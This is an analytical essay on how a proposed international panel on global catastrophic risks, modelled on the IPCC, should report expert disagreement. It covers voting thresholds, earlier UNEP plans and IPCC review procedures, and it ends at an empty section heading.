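# An international panel on global catastrophic risks: how its reports should handle expert disagreement

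## Catastrophic risks and the reasons experts disagree about them

A global catastrophic risk is a risk that human civilisation will collapse worldwide or that humanity will die out. The usual candidates are nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change, a large asteroid or comet impact, a supervolcanic eruption and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) uses this definition in proposing an international panel to assess such risks. *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, an online version of the proposal, finds that nearly all of the worst disasters on record fall short of it. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, the 1918 influenza 1 to 2 per cent and the Black Death about 13 per cent, and civilisation survived each time.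 The one possible exception it identifies is the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Sumatra some 74,000 years ago, which by some accounts left only a few thousand people alive.

Governments that want to know how large such risks are can commission a scientific assessment, a report in which appointed experts judge existing research for decision-makers without doing new research. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, follows historians who trace the practice to the nineteenth century, when vaccination was one of its main subjects. According to them, an assessment has to review what experts know about a problem, judge how good the evidence is and offer findings that help to solve it.

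The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up in 1988. Thousands of scientists volunteer to write its reports, which appear roughly every six years and cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and the options for limiting it. The IPCC's members are states, and government representatives approve the reports' outlines and final content. This design was a response to distrust of earlier assessments. One observer had likened the six experts on an earlier advisory group to private consultants, and many developing countries distrusted assessments in which their own scientists and officials had taken no part. Pearce and Mahony write in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that the IPCC's success prompted the creation of a similar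 body for biodiversity in 2012 and calls for another on antimicrobial resistance, although they doubt that the model transfers easily.

The IPCC aims for consensus, which means that participants generally agree on a statement and none insists on blocking it. Unanimity is stricter because every participant must endorse the statement. If a scientist finds a sentence too cautious but lets it stand, there can be consensus without unanimity. Skodvin gives several reasons why environmental assessments turned to consensus from the 1970s onwards. Agreement shows which knowledge is settled enough to act on. Visible disagreement can weaken public confidence in the experts, and policymakers may use it as an excuse to delay. How far a panel on global catastrophic risks could do the same depends on how much its experts have to agree about.

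### Why the evidence leaves room for disagreement

Experts have a good deal of evidence about asteroid impacts. Astronomers can observe objects that come near Earth and compute their orbits, and geologists can study the traces of past impacts. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of five million near-Earth objects over 150 years, which produced three impacts, or four in a billion per object per year. Multiplying this rate by an estimated 22,800 real objects of 140 metres or more gives about 9 chances in 100,000 a year, or one impact in roughly 11,000 years. Three impacts is a small sample, and one more or one fewer would have changed the result to 12 or 6 in 100,000. Even so, the result falls within the range of earlier estimates. The paper's table lists eight estimates including its own, the oldest from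 1941, and all of them lie between 1 and 50 in 100,000 a year.

Nobody can do the same for an engineered pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that there is no historical record of biological catastrophes on this scale, and they tried three substitutes:

- An informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 2 per cent for human extinction through an engineered pandemic by 2100.
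- A calculation multiplied the yearly chance that research on dangerous pathogens starts a pandemic by a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic would end humanity, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. The result was between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million a year.
- An extrapolation extended the statistical pattern of deaths in past attacks and wars up to five billion deaths. It gave 1.4 in a million a year for terrorism and 5 in 10 million for biological warfare.

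The survey's 2 per cent, spread over the years to 2100, comes to about 2 in 10,000 a year. That is more than 150 times the highest of the calculated figures and about 14,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because each calculation covers only one route to disaster, but the survey's figure is still about 80 times the sum of the highest figures. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) likewise found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent but little evidence for judging the risk from engineered ones.

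Researchers also disagree because they have to use models outside the range in which anyone has tested them. The extrapolation runs to five billion deaths, but no terrorist attack has come near a million. Asteroid research has the same weakness when it estimates the consequences of impacts rather than their frequency. A very large impact could throw up enough dust to stop photosynthesis, but Nugent and colleagues explain that there is little data for checking models of such global effects. Researchers make do with evidence from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and traces of ancient impacts.

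An untested model matters most when it yields a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe after a report has put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

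Suppose an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but has one chance in a thousand of being flawed. If the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw alone adds one in a million to the probability, a thousand times the reported figure. The flaw could lie in the background theory, the model or the arithmetic. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand, since a statistical study of biomedical papers suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Two experts can therefore accept the same calculation and still give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, because one of them trusts the argument more. For an event with a probability of 10 per cent, the same doubt would hardly change the estimate.

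Differences in method between fields add to the difficulty. A volcanologist works from deposits, an astronomer works from orbits, and someone who studies nuclear war has to judge what political leaders might do in a crisis. Willis and colleagues chose not to make probabilities the main product of their assessment, partly because the evidence was thin and partly because comparing six such different risks by a single number would have obscured more than it clarified. Instead, they asked the same set of questions about each risk's processes, consequences and evidence. Some risks also span several fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants complained of a shortage of people who understand both AI development and the areas, such as biology, in which AI might do harm.

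### Five kinds of disagreement

Experts who give different answers may disagree about data, models, prior assumptions, definitions or values. Finding out which is useful, because further research helps much more with some of these disagreements than with others.

Disagreements about data are the easiest to resolve. Nugent and colleagues cite three estimates of the share of near-Earth asteroids above 140 metres that surveys have found: 38 per cent, 47 per cent and a little over 55 per cent. About 10,500 such objects were known at the time, so the lowest and highest estimates imply total populations of roughly 27,600 and 19,100. Further searching will settle the question, and better measurement has already helped. The team with the lowest figure considered it consistent with the highest, citing recent recalculations of the asteroids' brightness.

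Researchers who share most of their data can also disagree because they model the world differently. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) gives one close encounter between Earth and an asteroid larger than 420 metres about every 4,620 years, whereas Farnocchia and Chodas gave 7,500 years in 2021. Part of the difference comes from the data, since the earlier study assumed a population 10 per cent smaller. Another part comes from how the studies model Earth's gravity, which pulls passing objects inwards and affects slow ones more. Farnocchia and Chodas used a distribution of speeds across the whole population, while the newer calculation treats each object separately. Both studies set out their steps, so a reader can trace where they differ. Researchers can use observations to decide between models if they can check the predictions in time,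 which is seldom possible for a worldwide catastrophe.

A prior assumption, or prior, is the probability a person assigns to something before seeing a given piece of evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that priors matter so much in this field because long-run frequencies are often unavailable for rare events, so analysts start from an expert's degree of belief and update it as data arrive. Suppose one expert begins at 1 in 100 that a technology is catastrophically dangerous, another begins at 1 in 10,000, and both see a test result that is ten times likelier if the danger is real. The first moves to about 9 per cent and the second to about 0.1 per cent, and both have reasoned correctly. A long series of such results would bring their estimates together. A century without a catastrophe would do very little to close the gap, because it is almost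 equally likely whether the risk was 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives figures from a forecasting tournament in which subject experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and forecasters with strong track records put it at 1 per cent. Differing priors may partly explain this disagreement.

Some apparent disputes about probability are disputes about words. The U.S. Code applies the term "global catastrophic risk" to any event that could "significantly harm or set back" civilisation worldwide, which is a lower threshold than collapse. *Extinction of the human species* gives two numerical thresholds, one of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another of 10 per cent of the world's population. The 1918 influenza meets the first threshold but not the second. Willis and colleagues observe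 that cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, might also meet the first, although hardly anyone means to include it. Published probabilities also differ in what they measure. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* sets the 2 per cent from the Oxford survey beside the philosopher Toby Ord's 3 per cent for engineered pandemics, but the survey asked about extinction by 2100, while Ord covers the next hundred years and includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Willis and colleagues call uncertainty "aleatory" when research could reduce it and "epistemic" when it could not, which reverses the usual convention. Experts can resolve such differences by agreeing on terms, but not by gathering more evidence.

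Disagreements about values are the hardest case. Two people may agree that a measure would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million but disagree about whether it is worth the cost. Willis and colleagues describe a utilitarian argument that preventing extinction deserves very high priority even when its probability is low, because perhaps 80 trillion people could still be born. They contrast this with the political scientist Joseph Nye's objection to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", and with the view that people owe more to those already suffering from known harms. Evidence about costs and effects cannot determine how much risk is acceptable or how much a future life should count, but it can narrow the dispute, for instance by identifying measures that serve both sides, such as making communities more resilient to disasters of any size.

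### Three ways to report disagreement

In practice the five kinds occur together. Willis and colleagues report that estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 per cent, and all five could contribute to a spread like that. An assessment panel has three main ways to deal with such a spread.

The panel can report only the consensus, leaving out any statement that a participant insists on blocking. On engineered pandemics, it might then write that the tools for altering pathogens are becoming cheaper and more widely available, without giving a probability. Pearce and Mahony accept that consensus can strengthen scientific authority and suits policymakers who want unambiguous statements, but they warn that pursuing it can leave out uncertain findings and conflicts between experts.

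The panel can report a range, meaning the spread of expert estimates, with or without a central value. "Negligible to more than 80 per cent" is a range without a central value. A range shows how far apart the experts are but not why, and its ends are comparable only if all the experts were answering the same question.

Or it can map the positions by setting out the competing views, the evidence each relies on and the point where they diverge. For the pandemic estimates, that would mean showing how much weight each side gives to the past. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that their calculations, which rest on historical data, leave out technology that puts advanced bioweapons within reach of many more people, which they regard as the main source of future risk. Someone who expects that change has a reason, which a sceptic lacks, to put the risk far above the calculated figures. Bressler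 and Alstott left room for all three forms of reporting when they wrote that their panel should convey "consensus, disagreement, and uncertainty" and need not seek consensus.

### Policy-relevant and policy-prescriptive advice

A panel must also decide how close to come to recommending action. Policy-relevant advice describes the likely results of each option, while policy-prescriptive advice recommends one. For example, "a new survey telescope would find most of the remaining asteroids above 140 metres" is policy-relevant, and "governments should pay for the telescope" is policy-prescriptive. The recommendation also depends on how much the added safety is worth compared with other uses of the money, which astronomy cannot determine.

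The IPCC's rule is to be "policy relevant, never policy prescriptive". Pearce and Mahony report criticism that this caution has made its reports less useful, and their main example shows that the rule is also hard to follow. Many IPCC scenarios that kept warming below the agreed danger threshold relied on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air that barely existed and would have required enormous areas of land for energy crops. Although these scenarios were not recommendations, they made the threshold look attainable while leaving open whether any society would accept the means. Bressler and Alstott want the panel they propose to make explicit policy recommendations, which would oblige its members to deal openly with disagreements about values as well as facts.

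## The 2023 proposal for a panel

Bressler and Alstott published their proposal in September 2023, in the proceedings of a Stanford conference on existential risks. They proposed the panel because no international expert body deals only with civilisational collapse and human extinction. Bodies such as the World Health Organization and the IPCC cover the worst outcomes as a small part of a much wider brief. The panel would write scientific assessments of these dangers for the UN and other bodies.

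### How the panel would work

The UN General Assembly would create the panel by resolution, as a subsidiary body. Bressler and Alstott think this is achievable because the General Assembly adopts most resolutions without a vote, including the one that endorsed the IPCC in 1988. The panel would also be cheap. For comparison, they put the IPCC's budget at about $4.5 million a year.

Each participating country would appoint one delegate to a Delegates Assembly to represent it both politically and scientifically. The delegates would hold a large meeting in person every five years and shorter ones annually, and would vote remotely in between so that finished reports would not have to wait for a meeting. They would elect an Executive Board of a chair and three vice-chairs from different disciplines, with at least one vice-chair from a developing economy and one from a developed economy.

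Two working groups would run the reports, although the delegates could decide on a different division. The first would cover specific risks, and the proposal suggests eight: nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, climate change, biodiversity loss, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second would cover topics that cut across them, such as forecasting methods, the way shocks spread through complex systems, and the costs and benefits of prevention. Each group would have an elected board of five and between five and ten staff. A report would go through six steps:

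1. The working group's board proposes a topic. Delegates have one month to vote, and the topic needs 90 per cent approval.
2. The board chooses two team leads, one from a developing and one from a developed economy, who recruit a task force of volunteer authors. For a report on a specific risk, one lead is a natural scientist or engineer and the other a social scientist.
3. The task force drafts its findings in about a year. A review monitor, a volunteer expert from outside the task force, sends the draft to reviewers and settles disputes between them and the authors. The authors must respond to the comments, which the panel later publishes without names.
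4. The authors revise the findings, and the team leads draft a technical summary and a Summary for Policymakers. The second of these contains the policy recommendations. Every author may suggest some, but the two leads decide which go in.
5. Experts review the new draft. Delegates have two months to comment and to vote on each recommendation, so that the authors learn how much support it has.
6. The authors make their last changes, and the delegates vote on whether to endorse the report.

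In the third year of each five-year cycle, the working group boards would start condensing their reports into one summary per group, and delegates would vote on the summaries at the fourth annual meeting. Bressler and Alstott expect these summaries to be the panel's most widely read publications.

### Ninety per cent of the delegates

Under Bressler and Alstott's proposal, the reports need not seek consensus, and one of their major tasks is to present "long tail" ideas, which lie "outside the range of consensus of probable futures" but still deserve policymakers' attention. The proposed voting rule works against both provisions, because 90 per cent of the delegates must endorse each line of the Summary for Policymakers.

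Suppose 195 delegates vote, the number of IPCC member countries. At least 90 per cent must agree, which means 176 delegates. If 20 refuse, support for a line falls to 89.7 per cent and the panel has to delete it, even if it only reports what a minority of experts believe. In votes on topics, delegates who miss the deadline count neither for nor against. The proposal leaves open whether the same rule applies to votes on the text. If it does, fewer refusals would be enough to delete a line when turnout is lower.

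| Delegates voting | Endorsements needed | Refusals that delete a line |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | 176 | 20 |
| 150 | 135 | 16 |
| 100 | 90 | 11 |
| 50 | 45 | 6 |

This is still more permissive than consensus, which a single government can block. With 195 delegates voting, the nine nuclear-armed states would need eleven allies to delete a line, but on nuclear weapons allies are easy to find. A summary might report in one line that some experts credit nuclear deterrence with preventing major wars, and in another that others think it makes an accidental nuclear war more likely. NATO, whose strategy relies on deterrence, has 32 members. On the other side, Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, count 68 states that had joined the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons by late 2022. Either camp could delete the line it disliked, and if both did, the summary would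 contain neither view.

Bressler and Alstott ask delegates who endorse the full findings to confirm that the report gives a fair assessment of current knowledge. A delegate could do that for a passage about a view that his or her government rejects. Bressler and Alstott set no such test for the individual lines of the summary. If they did, a delegate who refused the line "some experts put the risk above 10 per cent" would have to argue that it misreports the experts, which is harder than disagreeing with them. Governments could still vote in bad faith, but they would find it harder to justify their votes.

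The proposal is also inconsistent about the threshold for approval. In their introduction, Bressler and Alstott say that scientific findings will face a lower threshold than policy recommendations, for which they require 90 per cent. Their detailed procedure, however, requires 90 per cent for every vote and varies only how much text is voted on at a time. Delegates vote once on the findings as a whole, section by section on the technical summary and line by line on the Summary for Policymakers. A single vote on the whole may well be easier to win, since few delegates would reject an entire report over one paragraph. But if 20 delegates did, the panel would lose all the findings.

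A minority view would therefore be more likely to survive in the detailed findings than in the five-year summary, the part that ministers read. To reach that summary, it would probably have to pass a second line-by-line vote, and no outside experts would review the summary. Recommendations face the same hurdle. To illustrate the trial vote in step five, Bressler and Alstott imagine that 68 per cent of delegates approve a recommendation. With 195 voting, that is about 133 delegates, 43 fewer than the recommendation would eventually need.

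The vote on topics gives governments more power than any of these. Twenty refusals could keep the panel from examining a risk, leaving no findings in which to record a disagreement. Once work on a report has begun, reviewers can record disagreement in their published comments, which delegates cannot block. Authors have less protection because the proposal does not provide for minority statements, signed texts that set out a view the majority rejects. If the team leads overruled an author, the author could resign or complain in public but could not dissent in the report itself.

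### One panel or several

Bressler and Alstott want a single panel partly so that it can compare risks on the same basis. Reports on specific risks would follow a common outline covering the severity of direct and indirect harm and its scope, timing and likelihood. A government with a limited budget needs this kind of comparison to decide between, say, a telescope and a vaccine factory.

What the comparison requires is clearer from Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, who also want to assess all such risks in one study. Their threshold is lower than collapse, since they include any significant harm to global civilisation. They measure the cost-effectiveness of an action *a* as

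ECE(*a*) = X × [P₀ − P(*a*)] / C(*a*),

where P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, P(*a*) the probability with it, C(*a*) the cost and X the severity of the catastrophe. If X is the same in every case, it cancels out when two actions are compared. Suppose one measure costs 100 million dollars and lowers the probability by 1 in 100,000, while another costs a billion and lowers it by 5 in 100,000. The first then buys twice as much safety per dollar.

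X is not the same in every case, as Baum and Barrett acknowledge. If the second measure prevents extinction and the first prevents a disaster from which civilisation would recover, the ranking reverses once extinction counts as more than twice as bad. Experts also disagree about how much worse extinction would be. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing everyone is far greater than the difference between losing nobody and losing 99 per cent. Baum and Barrett object that he assumes the survivors would soon rebuild. If they never did, the two disasters could be comparable losses. A single panel would have to address this dispute openly, because its authors on nuclear war and on asteroids would need either a shared assumption about recovery or a reason for using different ones. Separate panels could adopt different assumptions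 without noticing.

The other argument for a single panel is that risks affect one another. Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues (2022), in *A call for an international research program on the risk of a global polycrisis*, write that scientists know a great deal about individual global risks but little about the causal links among them. The Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* gives an example in which AI makes cyberattacks more capable while the systems that control nuclear weapons are old, which raises the danger of war by miscalculation. An AI panel and a nuclear panel could each leave that danger to the other. Different risks can also lead to the same failure. In a framework that Sundaram and Mani describe, an asteroid strike leads to a global catastrophe because people lack the means to deflect the asteroid, the impact throws up a vast cloud of dust, and food production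 collapses in the dark. Smoke from a nuclear war could have the same effect on harvests, so reports on the two risks would need the same agricultural scientists. Yet Sundaram and Mani find that governments mostly manage these risks one hazard at a time.

The case for separate panels is that each could have the relevant expertise and a narrower focus. An expert on volcanic deposits has little to contribute to a debate about AI. Bressler and Alstott's design partly addresses this problem, since each task force would consist of specialists. It does less to help the delegates, who would vote on everything from pathogens to orbital mechanics. With only one assembly, a dispute over one report could also affect others. For example, a government angry about the nuclear report could refuse to endorse the volcano report, or offer its vote on one in return for changes to the other.

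Separate panels could provide most of the benefits of comparison without a single assembly. They could agree on definitions, the period their probabilities cover and a common outline, and appoint a joint group for risks that interact. Where a risk already has a panel, this looks easier than putting a new body above it. A single panel has most to offer on the risks that no panel covers and on the links between risks.

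### Earlier and rival plans

Governments have already rejected a similar idea. In 2002 the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) asked for further thought on an intergovernmental panel on global environmental change, which would have covered climate, biodiversity and other environmental problems together. UNEP then asked 627 governments, organisations and scientific institutions how it could improve its assessments, and held talks in Nairobi in January 2004.

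According to IISD's *Intergovernmental Consultation on Strengthening UNEP's Scientific Base* (2004), a record of the talks, Germany, France, Norway, Hungary, Kyrgyzstan and the European Union spoke in favour of the panel. Nine countries spoke against it, among them the United States, Japan, Brazil and Cuba. The American delegate argued that a panel would politicise scientific assessment. When Pakistan asked what a preparatory meeting of experts had thought of the idea, the head of the International Council for Science replied that the scientific community was divided.

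The delegates then argued about how to record their disagreement. The United States, Egypt and Russia saw no need to give the reasons for and against, since the draft already mentioned that views differed. The United States also opposed an EU request to mention the need for an expert review of the question. The final text noted the "present differences in views" on establishing a panel but did not explain them. A negotiated summary of a scientific dispute could easily leave out the reasons too.

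By the end of March the plan had failed. The journalist Ehsan Masood reported that, of the 59 governments that answered UNEP's consultation, 26 favoured the panel, six thought it could be useful and 19 opposed it. This fell short of the broad agreement UNEP was seeking. Critics asked which disciplines the panel should include and expected it to conflict with existing bodies such as the IPCC. Most governments thought the panel would be very hard to fund. Several developing countries preferred help with their own scientific capacity, and an Indian official said that countries did not want "yet another new body". UNEP's next plan, a framework called Environment Watch, dates from 2005 (UNEP 2009), and UNEP was still consulting on it in 2007.

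These objections apply at least as strongly to Bressler and Alstott's panel, because it would cover nuclear weapons and AI as well as the environment. The low cost they expect would not guarantee support, and the quick passage of the IPCC resolution in 1988 may be a poor guide to their panel's chances. In 2012 governments created a panel for biodiversity alone, eight years after refusing the broader one. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a panel with a narrow remit is easier to get approved.

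Other plans for work across risks have mostly taken forms that involve less negotiation:

- **Surveys.** *Our Common Agenda*, a report by the UN Secretary-General in 2021, proposed regular reporting on global risks. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* describes one version of the idea, a "Futures Lab" that would report on long-term trends and catastrophic risks. For its first Global Risk Report, the United Nations (2024) asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 risks, from pollution to large-scale war.
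- **Research networks.** Homer-Dixon and colleagues want scientists to investigate the links between risks, whereas Bressler and Alstott's panel would only review existing work. As Royal Roads University reports, Homer-Dixon and his co-author Johan Rockström suggested a global consortium of nationally funded institutes for the purpose. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Building a Science-Policy Interface* sums up a smaller effort, in which people from more than 30 organisations worked on the governance of catastrophic risks between 2021 and 2023.
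- **Independent bodies.** *The International Risk Governance Council* recounts the history of a Swiss foundation that studied emerging risks, including synthetic biology and the deliberate cooling of the climate, from 2003 to 2023. It concludes that the world still needs a neutral convener of this kind. The Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit organisation, publishes a report on catastrophic risks every two years, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025).
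- **National assessments.** A law of 2022 requires the US government to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, which is why RAND (2024) produced the assessment by Willis and colleagues. For New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson (2021) proposed a central body that would be apolitical and transparent.

The UN surveys come closest to the proposed panel in scope, but they measure what people believe about risks. The United Nations repeated the survey in 2026 with 1,300 respondents in 155 countries. Large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking by imminence, and 36 per cent of respondents expected it within a year (Xinhua, *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk*, 2026). Biological risks and new pandemics fell most in perceived importance. The survey does not show whether the danger of a pandemic had actually fallen or whether people were thinking about it less,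 six years after Covid-19. A panel that reviewed the evidence could address that question. It could also correct an imbalance in UN documents, where 67 of 97 mentions of existential risks concerned nuclear war, according to Boyd and Wilson's *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers* (2020).

### What the panel could not publish

Some evidence about catastrophic risks is dangerous to publish. Suppose an expert believes that an engineered pandemic is much more likely than her colleagues think, because she knows of a cheap way to make a virus more transmissible. The panel could safely publish her estimate, but publishing her reason would help anyone who wanted to make such a virus. Without the reason, readers would be inclined to discount her estimate as an outlier. Her colleagues could not answer her in public either, since a convincing rebuttal might have to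 explain which step of the method fails.

Organisations that prepare for biological attacks already withhold material of this sort. Sundaram and Mani describe a UN framework for coordinating the response to a deliberate release of a pathogen. The UN offices and project participants involved keep its specific scenarios confidential. Bressler and Alstott's design has no rule for such material, and two of its provisions would make it harder to withhold. The panel would publish all reviewers' comments online, including any in which a reviewer explained a dangerous method to dispute an estimate. It would also send drafts to the delegates of every participating country before publication.

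Secrecy causes a related difficulty with nuclear weapons. Governments do not publish the details of how they would decide to launch, so a panel that reviews published literature would never see them. Experts with a security clearance might then disagree with those without one for reasons they could not disclose.

The panel could ask a small group of vetted reviewers to read the withheld material and report publicly on its effect. They might say, for example, that four of the nine reviewers raised their estimates after reading it and none lowered them. Readers would still have to take the reasons on trust, but they would know that reasons existed and whether they raised or lowered the estimates. Someone independent of the delegates would have to decide what to withhold. Otherwise a government could remove an unwelcome argument by calling it hazardous, and some would be tempted to. The treaty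 banning biological weapons has no system for verifying compliance, and in 2022 Russia formally accused Ukraine and the United States of violating it. The countries that met to discuss the charge reached no consensus, and the UN Security Council rejected a Russian draft resolution for an investigation, largely because evidence was lacking. Delegates from all three countries could sit in the assembly that votes on the panel's biological reports.

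### Whether a panel would polarise the risks

In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter objected that a body modelled on the IPCC might make catastrophic risks as politically divisive as climate change. The commenter argued that the IPCC developed when governments were keen to cooperate on the environment, but still did little to change climate policy. Since then, rivalry between the great powers has increased and populist movements have turned against international institutions. Telling voters that an international panel of experts demands a costly measure, such as limits on AI development, could now do more harm than good. The commenter preferred efforts led by individual countries.

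Bressler replied that the two approaches support each other. The United States has produced its own National Climate Assessment alongside the IPCC's reports, and many of the same scientists have worked on both. He also denied that the IPCC had done much to polarise the climate debate. In his experience, speakers who oppose climate action often make a point of accepting the IPCC's main findings, so as not to seem unreasonable, and argue about costs and policy instead.

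The commenter, however, was concerned with what an international panel represents to people who resent such bodies, whatever the panel does. Bressler answered that the IPCC had been a target of polarisation rather than a cause, and that campaigners would have fought over climate policy just as hard without it. He gave the biodiversity panel as a more recent example, which to his knowledge has not faced credible accusations of polarising anyone. The reply was that biodiversity is not a national political issue in the United States, so nobody had a motive to attack the panel.

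That rejoinder is good, because AI and pandemics are far more prominent issues than biodiversity. The later US withdrawal from the IPCC also shows that such a body can become a target, though not that it made the underlying dispute worse. Both sides offered only impressions on that point. The commenter's worry applies most to the recommendations. A government that resents being told what to do can attack them without disputing any of the science, and may then distrust the findings in the same report.

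Bressler also concedes that the new panel's findings would probably be more conservative than a single country's, because many countries would have to approve them. He thinks the IPCC's findings, which 195 countries have to approve, tend to be more conservative than those of the National Climate Assessment for the same reason. He still sees a use for the panel's findings, since they would indicate which policies governments around the world might accept. That would be useful information about governments, but a panel that is supposed to report "long tail" ideas would be filtering out the ones that governments find hardest to accept.

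Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* expected a panel for AI to face the same pressure. They thought the IPCC's reliance on consensus had exposed it to governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and that AI developers would have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to prefer them too. They saw no easy way to protect a panel from such pressure while keeping the legitimacy that comes from broad participation. The 90 per cent rule is one possible compromise, and the figure could be lower. If 195 delegates voted under a two-thirds rule, 130 endorsements would be enough to keep a line and 66 refusals would delete it. The report would keep more sentences that governments found uncomfortable, but more governments could say they had never agreed to them.

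## How the IPCC and similar bodies agree on a text

Governments in the IPCC try to reach consensus on a report's summary, while the authors are responsible for the underlying chapters. The IPCC does not require a fixed percentage of governments to support a finding, whereas Bressler and Alstott's panel would require 90 per cent. The IPCC's procedures (2013) set out the stages from a report's outline to its publication.

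A claim in the fourth assessment (2007) shows how these stages work, because the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies are on record. According to the chapter on Asia, the chance that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The claim had no sound evidence behind it, and it caused a scandal when this was discovered. In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), reconstructs how the claim got through to publication.

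### From the outline to the finished chapter

Work on a report begins with a meeting to draft its outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders nominate the experts who attend. The member governments then decide whether to commission the report, and they agree on its outline, schedule and budget. This lets them influence which questions the report will cover before the writing begins.

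Governments and observer organisations propose authors. The scientists who lead each working group choose from these lists and can add others whose work they know. They have to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and sexes, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors. The lead authors write a first draft, which must "clearly identify disparate views" that have significant scientific support and give the arguments for them. For its claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, the Asia chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report cited a 2005 report by the conservation organisation WWF, which had not gone through a journal's peer review.

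Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Six experts reviewed the glacier section and none criticised it. The authors then revise the draft and send it to experts and governments together. In the second round, the section drew 12 comments from experts, two of them about the false claim. One reviewer noticed that the draft predicted both that the glaciers would vanish by 2035 and that they would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Another doubted that the claim held for the large Karakoram glaciers in the western Himalaya and cited research suggesting that they were growing. The authors noted that they had missed the contradiction and could not obtain the Karakoram studies, and they left the text unchanged.

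Each chapter has two to four review editors, who are supposed to prevent this. They may not be authors or reviewers of the same material, and they must make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. But the lead authors have the final say, and the editors have many comments to check. Experts and governments sent 671 comments on the second draft of the Asia chapter alone, and 37,078 on the working group's whole report over both rounds of review. The InterAcademy Council concluded that the review editors had failed in the glacier case. It also found that editors in general did not always make authors explain why they had rejected a comment.

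The Indian government objected too. It called the conclusion "very drastic" in a comment on the draft summary and asked the authors to add a reference or delete it. They replied that they had removed the boxes of text and cut each region to 8 to 10 lines. The date did not appear in the published Summary for Policymakers but remained in the chapter, which governments examine much less closely. The IPCC distinguishes three levels of endorsement:

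| Text | Level | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Full report of a working group | Acceptance | Agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line |
| Longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the working groups' findings | Adoption | Go through it section by section, about a page at a time |
| Summaries for Policymakers | Approval | Discuss and agree every line |

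Governments thus accepted a 938-page volume that contained the glacier claim. The IPCC expressed regret for the error in January 2010, nearly three years later.

### Approving the summary line by line

The co-chairs of a working group are responsible for drafting its Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments review this draft alongside the second draft of the full report, and governments comment in writing on a later version. Delegates then meet for several days to settle the wording. For the Synthesis Report, the procedures allow five to seven working days to approve a summary of 5 to 10 pages and adopt a longer text of 30 to 50 pages. The InterAcademy Council observed that these meetings often end with an all-night session, which favours people with stamina and countries with large delegations.

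Authors take part in these sessions, and they and the co-chairs can refuse any change they consider inconsistent with the full report. They have less power over omissions. A short summary leaves out nearly everything in a thousand-page report, so omitting one more finding does not contradict it. Delegates who cannot agree on a sentence can drop it or make it vaguer. O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck observed the approval sessions of the sixth assessment. In *Inside the IPCC* (2024), they write that delegates edit the text to reach consensus, "sometimes at the expense of clarity", and that this intensive procedure gives the summary a kind of authority that helps international climate policy to proceed.

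Authors can also find it awkward to refuse a change, because they may be sitting next to their own government's delegation, and some are government employees. Respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire raised more concerns about line-by-line approval than about any other part of the process. Many worried that delegates' suggestions were politically motivated, although the Council thought that governments with opposing agendas might cancel each other out. The pressure is not always to play risks down. A Dutch government agency found that the 2007 summary on the impacts of climate change concentrated more on harm than the full report did, and that governments had agreed to that emphasis.

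After governments accept a full report, its authors may still make substantive changes to bring it into line with the approved summary, but they must list these changes in writing. To keep governments from rewriting the science this way, the summary must be consistent with the facts in the full report, and the panel should consult the coordinating lead authors to ensure this. How well this safeguard works depends on whether the authors are willing to object at the end of a long meeting.

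### What the rules provide for dissent

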